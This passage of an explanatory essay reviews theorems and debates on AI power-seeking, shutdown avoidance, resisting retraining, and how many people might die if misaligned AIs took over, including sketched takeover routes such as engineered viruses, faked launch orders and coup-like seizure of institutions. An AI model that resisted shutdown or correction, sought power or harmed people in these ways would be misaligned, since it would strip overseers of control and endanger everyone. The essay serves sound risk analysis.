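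The paper's own, less dramatic example is a company that runs a website recommending content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. None can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The robot maximises a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the robot shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The robot then continues until revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the others are at zero, for a total of about 14. Anyone who checked only the early results would have thought the proxy was working well.

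### When human survival is the missing good

If *b* is the amount of resources people need to stay alive, this model predicts extinction only if something close to the six premises about indifferent AI is true. The model also assumes that no law or rival AI keeps *b* above the level people need, and that people can't change the AI's goal or switch it off once it has started. The theorem shows that something like the pessimists' conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it isn't evidence that a real AI would satisfy them.

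Results that assume an AI is completely indifferent to people can change if it cares about their survival even slightly. Suppose the AI maximises ln *a* + *w* ln *b*, where *a* and *b* are the AI's and people's shares of all resources and *w* is a small weight on people's survival. It then leaves people a share of *b* = *w*/(1 + *w*), so a weight of 0.001 gives them about 0.1% of all resources, which might be plenty. But if the AI maximises *a* + *wb*, so that it values each extra unit of resources for people as much as the one before, it leaves them nothing for any *w* below 1. Whether slight concern would save people therefore depends on how the AI values each extra unit for them, as well as on the size of *w*. They do much better if it cares most about the first units, which keep them alive.

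The AI must also never decide it has done well enough. An AI that was satisfied once *a* reached 0.99 could leave people 1% of everything, even if it gave them no weight.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two ways to avoid the bad result. In the first, the robot keeps every quantity that the proxy doesn't mention at its starting value. With a suitable proxy, any gain on the proxy is then a real gain for the person. They admit this would be hard in practice, because nobody has a full list of the things the robot mustn't disturb.

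The other way is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of something for a tiny gain before the next revision. The only safe policy would then be to switch it off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react, the person can keep choosing a proxy made of whatever matters most at that moment. This guarantees an improvement each time until several quantities matter equally. If the robot also leaves unmentioned quantities alone, a different choice of proxies leads to the best possible state.

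Pessimists doubt that people could rely on these conditions with a superintelligence. It might change the world very quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also stress that the robot must not interfere with the person's ability to adjust its goal, and an AI that wanted to achieve its current goal would have some reason to interfere. The bleak result therefore describes what an AI might do once people have lost control of it, but does not show whether they would lose control.

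### Most goals and the off switch

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorems on that question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each one. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward over time as possible. Turner and colleagues ask which actions would be optimal under most of the reward functions an agent could have, rather than assuming a particular one.

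Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one end state permanently, or go to a junction from which it can reach any of three other end states. The agent is scored only on the end state it reaches, and the reward in each end state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four end states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/4 and going to the junction with probability 3/4. With 99 end states beyond the junction, shutdown would be optimal with probability 1%.

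The result depends on the agent looking ahead. If it maximised only its next reward, and the reward at the junction came from the same distribution, it would be equally likely to choose either action.

The theorems don't require independent rewards. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states. If the rewards in the four end states are 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 possible arrangements, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six. They call an action better for "most" reward functions if it is better in at least as many of these arrangements as it is worse. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that avoiding shutdown in a small example is optimal for at least three-quarters of the arrangements, up from the earlier bound of at least half. They suggested that dying immediately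 in the video game *Pac-Man* is optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

"Power" has a technical meaning here. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the most reward that the agent could collect from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for agents that care more about the future. E means the average over the possible reward functions. Power is therefore roughly how well the agent could do from *s*, averaged across many different goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two randomly drawn rewards.

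This definition doesn't mention anyone else, so an agent can gain power without taking anything from people. It also assumes the agent knows the best plan for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some choice of numbers would win you the lottery, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win it. They suggest a modified definition for agents with limited knowledge. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that agents learn.

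Gaining more power in this sense isn't always optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal because it is a detour for most goals.

Turner and colleagues write in the paper that their results don't prove that superintelligent AIs would seek power. They only conjecture that agents that care a lot about the future would gather resources at others' expense. Turner himself has since criticised the theorems in the 2024 memo on counting arguments.

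### An agent that could count sheep

The philosopher David Thorstad listed five challenges to theorems of this kind in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). His newer paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as various ways of counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. In the small case above, replacing the single shutdown state with 97 harmless end states would give a 97% probability that entering Dreamland is optimal.

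If that were a good guide to real AI, developers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A more natural response is that an intelligent agent would realise that all these states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but notes that it undermines the original argument. If swapping one shutdown state for a thousand wouldn't change what a real agent does, we can't learn much from the model having only one. The cube factory raised the same difficulty, because its probabilities also depended on how one divided up the possibilities.

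Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about how an agent with particular values will behave by shuffling its rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If you swapped these values, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements in which he commits a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one, because that depends on how he came to have his values.

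Training could similarly reverse the result in the small case. If training made shutdown nine times as likely to have the highest reward as each of the other three end states, shutdown would be optimal with probability 9/12, or 75%.

Thorstad is more optimistic about training than this objection alone would justify. He thinks even an imperfect superintelligence would reliably learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As part of his evidence about moral understanding, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an obviously terrible plan, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable agent would do, because an AI can know what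 people think is right without caring about it.

### A better theorem, with limits

An agent that is still running can usually get whatever would have happened after its shutdown by doing nothing, and it can do other things as well. This gives it a reason to keep running, and the argument doesn't involve counting end states. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) builds a more general theory on this kind of comparison. He describes each position an agent could be in by the set of lotteries it offers, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

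Tarsney then gives the agent a random utility function. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent wants, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same lotteries and others too. If it extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival fits the first condition fairly well. Extra money or computing power comes closer to the second, though Tarsney says this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

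Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could correctly predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a pair of positions like these, for an agent that faces four possible outcomes:

- In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets equal chances of the other three.
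- In the second, it can pick one outcome to have a chance of 1/2, and each of the others has a chance of 1/6.

An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest a utility of 1 has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. It prefers the first because that protects it from the worst outcome. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest a utility of 0 has an expected utility of only 1/3 in the first position but 1/2 in the second, which gives it a better chance of the best outcome. We can't say which position an agent would find more useful without knowing something about its goals.

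Absolute power is an important exception. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can't be in a better position, whatever it wants, and being nearly all-powerful is nearly as good. But trying to gain such power may still be worse than cooperating with people. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an AI and a failed attempt to seize it is worth 0. The AI should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than the value it expects from cooperating, so if it expects 0.95 from cooperation, it needs more than a 95% chance.

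Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of AIs with a good chance of near-absolute power than of AIs in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power. His result therefore gives most support to people who expect one AI to become far stronger than everyone else, and much less to people who expect many AIs to hold one another in check. He isn't sure how much weight to give the overall argument for catastrophe, and says he hasn't shown that real AIs' goals would be close to random. He adds, reasonably, that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

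In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also studies agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that they favour choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve their desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power is among them. Gallow objects that some definitions of power, such as being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, make its usefulness trivial.

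Tarsney accepts that his first theorems are elementary, but he thinks they still matter because an agent that values a stronger position may run risks to reach it. That's a fair reply, but whether an agent would run those risks depends on how large they are. A real attempt to take over the world would be very risky, and he leaves the question of when an AI would think it worthwhile to future research.

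Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the claim that AIs would protect their goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to one of its goals. They may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent that ranks its options by its present goals, as agents normally do in decision theory, would still prefer a future in which it kept them. Such an AI could therefore still resist retraining.

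### Wanting power enough to cause a catastrophe

Thorstad thinks that arguments for instrumental convergence tend to blur three claims. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that these agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

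Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen and colleagues take the risk of destruction seriously but are sympathetic to a similar objection. They allow that AIs might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction.

This is a good objection to anyone who moves directly from "power is useful" to "AI will take over". It is weaker against people who already assume an indifferent AI, because such an AI would lack the sort of value that holds Thorstad back. He agrees that AIs could easily be misaligned to some degree, but points out that an AI which cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also count as misaligned. To predict a catastrophe, you would have to show that training is likely to produce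 an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that this concern hardly matters. None of the theorems shows this, because none of them models training.

Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' clearest result, which is about avoiding shutdown, doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower humanity, unless doing so was the only way, or the best way, to avoid being shut down. If an AI was already trying to disempower humanity, the result would help to explain why people couldn't simply turn it off.

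### From power to deaths

An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and are so meek that they would go along with anything one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the order. Among agents that want different things and won't give way, power is at least partly competitive. But Turner and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power in their sense would disempower others. Tarsney still treated this as an open question in 2025.

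A proof that AIs would disempower people also wouldn't prove that the AIs would kill them. The theorems about keeping options open could even count against killing. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it, and suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would reduce the robot's options. Similarly, an AI that had secured control could spare people now and kill them later, but if it killed everyone it might never be able to bring them back. Thorstad reports a related argument from Gallow that disempowering humans could itself reduce the AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

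This is not very reassuring, because people, unlike a vase, can build rival robots or occupy land that the robot could use. If living people threatened the AI's other options, killing them might preserve more options than it destroyed. Turner and colleagues' theorems show what is optimal for most goals, which is useful to people who don't know what an AI wants. But the AI itself may know exactly what it wants, and if its goal has no place for people, it has little reason to keep them alive in case they become useful for some other goal.

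Such an AI is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which takes everything it can from whatever its goal leaves out. Even then, people survive if the AI is willing to give up more to spare them than it would have to. The theorems don't quantify either amount, so anyone predicting how many people would die has to estimate both another way.

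## How many people would die after a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt guessed at both amounts in Redwood Research's notes on what fraction of people would die if misaligned AIs took over. His figures, like the others in this debate, are structured guesses. He picks a probability for each part of the question and combines them, but nobody has measured any of the inputs. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and says he ran out of time to discuss in detail why an AI might want to keep people alive, which his answer depends on most.

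### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt thinks AIs could cause mass death in three ways. They might kill people to gain or keep power, their industry might make the Earth uninhabitable, or they might want people dead.

For industry, he gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The chance that such a motive saves people is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%. He then adjusts slightly in humanity's favour, because the AIs might not want to expand quickly, or might have a large motive (he gives a 30% chance that they would give up more than a thousandth of their resources). He ends up with a 25% chance that industry kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

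| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industry doesn't cause extinction. The last column adds up to 24%, close to the total of about 25% that Greenblatt gives. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

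0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He doesn't show how he gets the 35%, but his other figures roughly support it. By those figures, industry kills about 16% of people on average when it doesn't kill everyone, and the takeover kills about 21% on average when it doesn't kill everyone. If the two are independent, together they kill 1 − 0.84 × 0.79, or about 34%, of people. AIs that want people dead would add a little more.

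An expected share of 50% is an average over futures in which everyone dies, futures in which hardly anyone does, and everything in between. It could therefore be correct even if Levin is right that an AI is unlikely to kill about half of humanity.

Whether an outcome counts as extinction depends partly on Greenblatt's 300-year limit. If AIs let everyone live a normal lifespan but prevented any more births, that would seem to count as extinction under his 2025 definition. In an earlier estimate, however, he explicitly didn't count such outcomes as killing.

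He gave that estimate in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023. He put the chance that the AI kills more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance that it then kills everyone at two-thirds, which gives a 33% chance of extinction. He later edited the comment to something more like a 40% chance that more than half of people die and a 20% chance that more than 99% do.

In a comment on Redwood Research's notes, he became more pessimistic again, raising the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35% and putting the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If that 25% is for industry alone and his other figures still hold, his overall chance of extinction is back to about a third. He attributed these changes to further thought, not to new data, so a difference of ten percentage points shouldn't be given much weight.

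### What it would cost to spare people

In his 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that an AI could add between a billionth and a trillionth to its resources by killing humans. Greenblatt's guess is similar. Both think that sparing humans would set the AI back mainly by delaying its industrial expansion.

If the distant galaxies an AI could reach slipped out of range over about ten billion years, the AI would lose about a ten-billionth of them by waiting a year, and about a twelfth of that by waiting a month.

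Greenblatt suggests that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause if necessary while it moved people into them. He thinks this would probably take less than a month. Sparing the Earth by growing in space instead would probably delay the AI by less than a year. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth of the AI's resources. Christiano adds that if progress is very fast, as MIRI pictures it, the delay would be hours or days rather than months. The AIs that MIRI worries about would then lose even less by sparing people.

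Another estimate comes from Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. An AI that surrounded the sun with collectors could leave a hole for the Earth. The Earth is a disc of radius 6.4 million metres at a distance of 150 billion metres, so it intercepts

(6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the sun's light, or slightly less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky also points out that eight billion human bodies run on only about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food would take far more energy than this, but it would still be much cheaper to keep people alive in shelters than to keep the whole planet in sunlight.

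Guarding the survivors would also take few resources for a sufficiently powerful AI. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on this and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it. The researcher Carl Shulman agreed and added that several superintelligent AI police officers per person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. If they're right, a very powerful AI wouldn't need to kill people to stop them building a rival.

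Christiano concludes that even a tiny preference for or against humans would matter more than the resources an AI could gain by killing them. He thinks most human societies would gladly spend far more than a trillionth of the world's income, about $100 a year, on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist.

But nobody runs a global programme on $100 a year. Causes that get money usually have a few supporters who care about them a great deal. Greenblatt himself raises a similar problem, that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unlike anything else they do, so an AI might slightly favour saving humans but never get around to it. He finds this plausible but unlikely. The AI might also need more resources than he assumes, because if it cared about people it might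 care just as much about whales and chimpanzees, and moving whole ecosystems to safety would be much harder.

### Whether a low price is enough

Yudkowsky doesn't think a misaligned AI would spare anyone just because it would give up very little by doing so. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about the same share of the sun's output as $77 was of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion when Yudkowsky made the comparison. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't give you $77 just because he is rich.

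Readers pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky had said that he wasn't denying Arnault's good deeds, only arguing that powerful agents don't give up even small amounts for goals they have no interest in. That's true, and it refutes the people he was answering, who thought the size of the solar system would protect the Earth even if the AI had no concern for humans. But it doesn't answer Christiano, who thinks an AI may well have some interest in human survival. When one reader made this complaint, another replied that the post was only meant to refute one bad argument.

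A better objection, from a commenter on Redwood Research's notes, is that caring slightly about people doesn't imply giving them a small share of your resources. If saving the Earth means giving up one galaxy in a billion, that is still a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

The objection separates two kinds of AI. As before, *c* is the share of its resources an AI would lose by sparing people, and *w* is the share it would give up to keep them alive. Let *N* be the number of galaxies it could reach.

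- A fixed-share AI has the same *w* however much it owns. It spares people if *w* > *c*.
- A comparing AI values people's survival at *v*, measured against the best use of one galaxy, which counts as 1. It spares them if *v* > *cN*.

Suppose *c* is a billionth and *N* is a billion, so that an AI must give up one galaxy to spare people. A fixed-share AI with a *w* of one in a million would give up as many as a thousand galaxies if it had to. A comparing AI with a *v* of 0.001 would kill everyone, although it would prefer people to live if it didn't have to give up anything. If both AIs could reach ten times as many galaxies and *c* stayed the same, the fixed-share AI would still spare people, but the minimum *v* at which a comparing AI would spare them would be ten times as high.

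Another commenter estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for one second could instead be used to perform about 10³⁹ calculations, which would take all of today's computers about three billion years. This might lead a comparing AI to use the matter for something else, but it wouldn't change what a fixed-share AI does, because the matter is still a negligible share of what it has.

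Greenblatt replied that by a small motive he means willingness to give up the necessary share. That makes his calculation consistent, but it means his 85% is the probability that an AI would be willing to give up that share, not just that it would have some preference for human survival. He thinks such willingness is fairly natural. Even relatively utilitarian people, who judge actions by how much good they do overall, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources if leaving them alone meant giving up so little.

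One critic called this human scope insensitivity, the tendency to care little more about a huge quantity than about a small one, and thought that anything like it would badly damage a superintelligence's general abilities. That seems too strong, because someone who refuses to kill can still be a superb engineer, and an AI could plan extremely well without ever breaking a particular rule. But the critic is right that Greenblatt's examples are all human, and a preference that doesn't harm an AI's abilities isn't necessarily likely to arise.

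An AI might also refuse to harm people without weighing them against galaxies. A commenter on Soares's post thought AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of any being whose interests matter. Such an AI would leave humans alone because they already existed, and would do the same for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, but it wouldn't create humans if there were none. This avoids the objection about peaches, because it isn't a preference about what to fill the universe with. But nobody knows whether this respect would survive whatever changes the AI made to its own values.

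### Whether weak preferences would be the right ones

Most people would like strangers, and perhaps even aliens, to be happy in their own way. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares argues that this is still a human value, and that an AI won't adopt it just because the value is generous. Christiano accepts this, but objects to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them.

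Christiano's main evidence is that humans care a little about creatures too weak to repay them. He guesses that people would collectively give up much more than a millionth of their resources for such creatures. Humans evolved to be kind without anyone intending it, whereas developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for seeming kind. Yudkowsky had listed about ten features of human history that encouraged kindness, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others, and concluded that AIs were very unlikely to end up the same way. Christiano concluded nearly the opposite, that if so many separate things can encourage kindness, other minds probably have some influences of their own that encourage it.

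Soares replies that training would probably distort any weak preferences an AI had about humans. He says he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that was slightly interested in people might likewise spend its small budget on something it found more appealing than the people who already exist. He made the same point to Greenblatt in 2025, adding that even if the AI liked existing people best, the result would probably still be bad.

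*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, argues that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that way. Most of them wouldn't lead it to give people even a small good future.

Christiano thinks the helper Soares describes would be strange, because someone who tries to help creatures and finds that they hate it normally tries something else. He argues that even a helper without a complete theory of the creatures' interests could tell that they don't want to die. He grants that some utilitarians might "help" people in a way that was as bad as murder, but considers this unusual. Another participant expects concern for existing creatures to disappear after enough reflection, because favouring them over better ones that could exist instead would seem arbitrary. Christiano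 doubts that people would conclude this, however long they thought about it.

His argument is stronger where people are concerned. If an AI wants what existing humans want for themselves, the fish example doesn't apply to it. But an AI could also be interested in humans the way a collector is interested in butterflies. One species is too little evidence to show which is more likely, let alone to justify near certainty that AIs would have no useful concern for people.

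A small concern for people could even make things worse. A participant in the same discussion asked why an AI with a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, but he was arguing only against the view that it wouldn't care at all. The participant thought a 50% chance of everyone dying sounded less alarming than it should, because survivors might suffer something worse than death.

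Survivors might also live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that decides to keep humanity around has no reason to look after people badly, and could do it as well as its chosen budget allows. The numerical estimates of deaths don't cover how survivors would live.

### Rescue by trade

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them because others valued them. It might meet, or expect to meet, aliens who would trade something for living humans. Greenblatt says that perhaps 60% of his confidence that AIs would have a small motive to spare people comes from the possibility of such trade.

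Some of the trade Christiano has in mind is acausal, meaning that two parties cooperate without communicating because each can predict what the other would do. For example, people who kept control of AI in some other part of reality might reward AIs that they predict would have spared humans. Christiano suggests that people could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and give them resources if they behave kindly. An AI that had really taken over would then have a reason to be kind, in case it was in one of these simulations.

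In his later comment, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough about keeping humans alive to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He gave a 75% chance that trade would lead them to spend as much, provided they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two motives were independent and these conditions held, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%. This is close to his original 85%, but without trade the chance would be 35%.

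Soares told Greenblatt that rescue by aliens looked "somewhat specific and narrow", and that he was sceptical of giving it more than a 50% chance. He thinks most versions would involve a step that most people would call death. For example, the AI might store a copy of your brain and sell it billions of years later to aliens, who might run several copies at once or alter your mind before waking it. But he has also said it's plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them.

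Another commenter compared the argument to Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because the possible reward is so large, which leaves unresolved what to do if several gods want different things. Some aliens might pay for a free human civilisation, while others might prefer an unspoiled frozen sample or want humans only as a curiosity. The AI would have to decide before it knew which aliens existed, and stored copies of people would leave it more options than living people would. It could rebuild the solar system later for a buyer who wanted it.

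Greenblatt answered that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for humans as death. That may be right, but his argument also requires that there are buyers with enough to offer, that they want people alive in a form people themselves would accept, and that the AI takes these distant or hypothetical buyers seriously. His 75% seems high for something so speculative, particularly since it leaves out two of the ways that trade might fail.

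One reader of Redwood Research's notes gave much lower figures: 1% for AIs caring about people because of their training, 1% for trade with humans elsewhere, and 5–10% for trade with aliens. The reader put the overall chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to 10% (0.125 × 0.80). The reader and Greenblatt therefore disagree about whether industry would probably kill almost everyone, even though they agree that preventing this would take few resources.

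### Why billions might die even if sparing them is cheap

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths, even though his arguments about the resources needed to spare people might seem to imply that few would die. He considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for deaths on that scale.

AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a delay, but one that delayed alone could lose a lot. Suppose two equally strong AIs double their industry every month and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their industrial strength. If one stops for a month to build shelters, it will get a third of the universe instead of half. If both stop, they will still get half each and together lose perhaps a hundred-billionth of the total. They could agree to stop together, but only if each could check that the other had stopped. AIs at war might also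 need to seize land or power stations from people immediately.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly become so strong that any conflict would be short. If he's right, Christiano's main reason to expect mass death is much weaker. The prediction that everyone would die then depends even more on the AI not caring enough about people to spare them.

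Christiano also thinks weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover. They might carry out threats they had made to force humans to give in, or be unable to make people harmless except by killing them. He adds that AIs could have preferences that conflict with human survival. An AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, dislike humans, or be too impatient to wait. He considers all of these more likely than an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them incidentally for their resources.

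An impatient AI would lose much more by sparing people. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a one-month delay would lose it about 0.08% of the total value, which is hundreds of thousands of times more than a billionth. But Greenblatt argues that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from a future it has to wait for, and is more likely to accept a deal that humans offer it now.

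### Deaths during the takeover

If killing people would help AIs win power, their willingness to spend a trillionth of their resources on keeping people alive won't offer much protection. Killing people might raise the AIs' chance of success by several percentage points, which would be worth far more to them than a trillionth of their resources. Only a strong preference for keeping people alive would then make much difference. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill a majority of people or almost nobody.

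His estimate was fairly low, partly because people who seize power in a coup usually kill only a small fraction of the country's population. Avoiding bloodshed is often their best strategy. A takeover that killed few people might also help AIs keep human allies while they still needed them.

Several commenters on Redwood Research's notes rejected the comparison, arguing that coup leaders normally want living people to rule, whereas AIs wouldn't need subjects. Greenblatt replied that some countries get most of their wealth from minerals and need very few of their citizens. A commenter answered that those countries' rulers still have to sell the minerals abroad, and that mass murder can bring sanctions. An AI that planned to take over the whole world wouldn't need foreign buyers.

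The commenters are right about what happens after a coup, but the comparison is more useful for explaining how people seize power. Coups often succeed because their leaders take control of a few important institutions and everyone else keeps following orders. An AI could do the same while people still ran the power stations and factories it depended on, and during that time a massacre would hurt it. People would lose this protection once robots could do that work, so coups are a better guide to the early stages of a takeover than to its end.

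Greenblatt also doubts that killing people would help an AI take over as much as his critics think. His example is *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario in which AIs gradually gain control. He argues that killing many people early in that story would only have made the outcome less predictable and provoked a stronger response. By the end, the AIs had so much power that the deaths made almost no difference to whether they won. He adds that it isn't clear how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%.

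Other commenters thought an AI slightly more capable than humanity would be the most dangerous. It would still be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and it could remove all these threats at once by releasing an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people. One argued that only an AI that became extremely powerful very quickly could safely leave humans alone, and said that Greenblatt considers such a jump unlikely.

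Another commenter worried that AIs might start a nuclear war by breaking into military systems or faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a billion people directly and less than a quarter of humanity in total, because he saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. If he's right, AIs trying to kill nearly everyone would have to do much more than start a war with existing weapons.

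## Whether an AI could kill everyone

Greenblatt and the people who dispute his figures start from AIs that have already taken over, so they mostly assume that those AIs could kill everyone. That assumption needs its own argument, because extinction can be the default result of misaligned AI only if such an AI would be able to cause it and would have either a reason to do so or no reason to avoid it.

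Today's AI systems don't seem able to kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But developers are working on long-term planning and access to real-world systems because customers want agents with both, so the finding could go out of date quickly.

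### RAND's search for a scenario

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They considered whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

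The team examined three broad threats and reached a different verdict on each:

- Nuclear war: even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- Disease: a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They couldn't rule out extinction by engineered disease, but an AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
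- Heating the planet: speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough. Mass production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The RAND report calls the last of these "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis" (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). But the team also found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

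They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that it would fail without all of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not impossible. He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

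One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis that no scenario exists, but the hypothesis is very hard to confirm, because finding three scenarios unconvincing doesn't rule out others. People who worry about superintelligence often add that it would think of methods no human has considered. That may be true, but nobody can check it, so it's a better reason to be unsure about RAND's verdict than to be confident of the opposite one.

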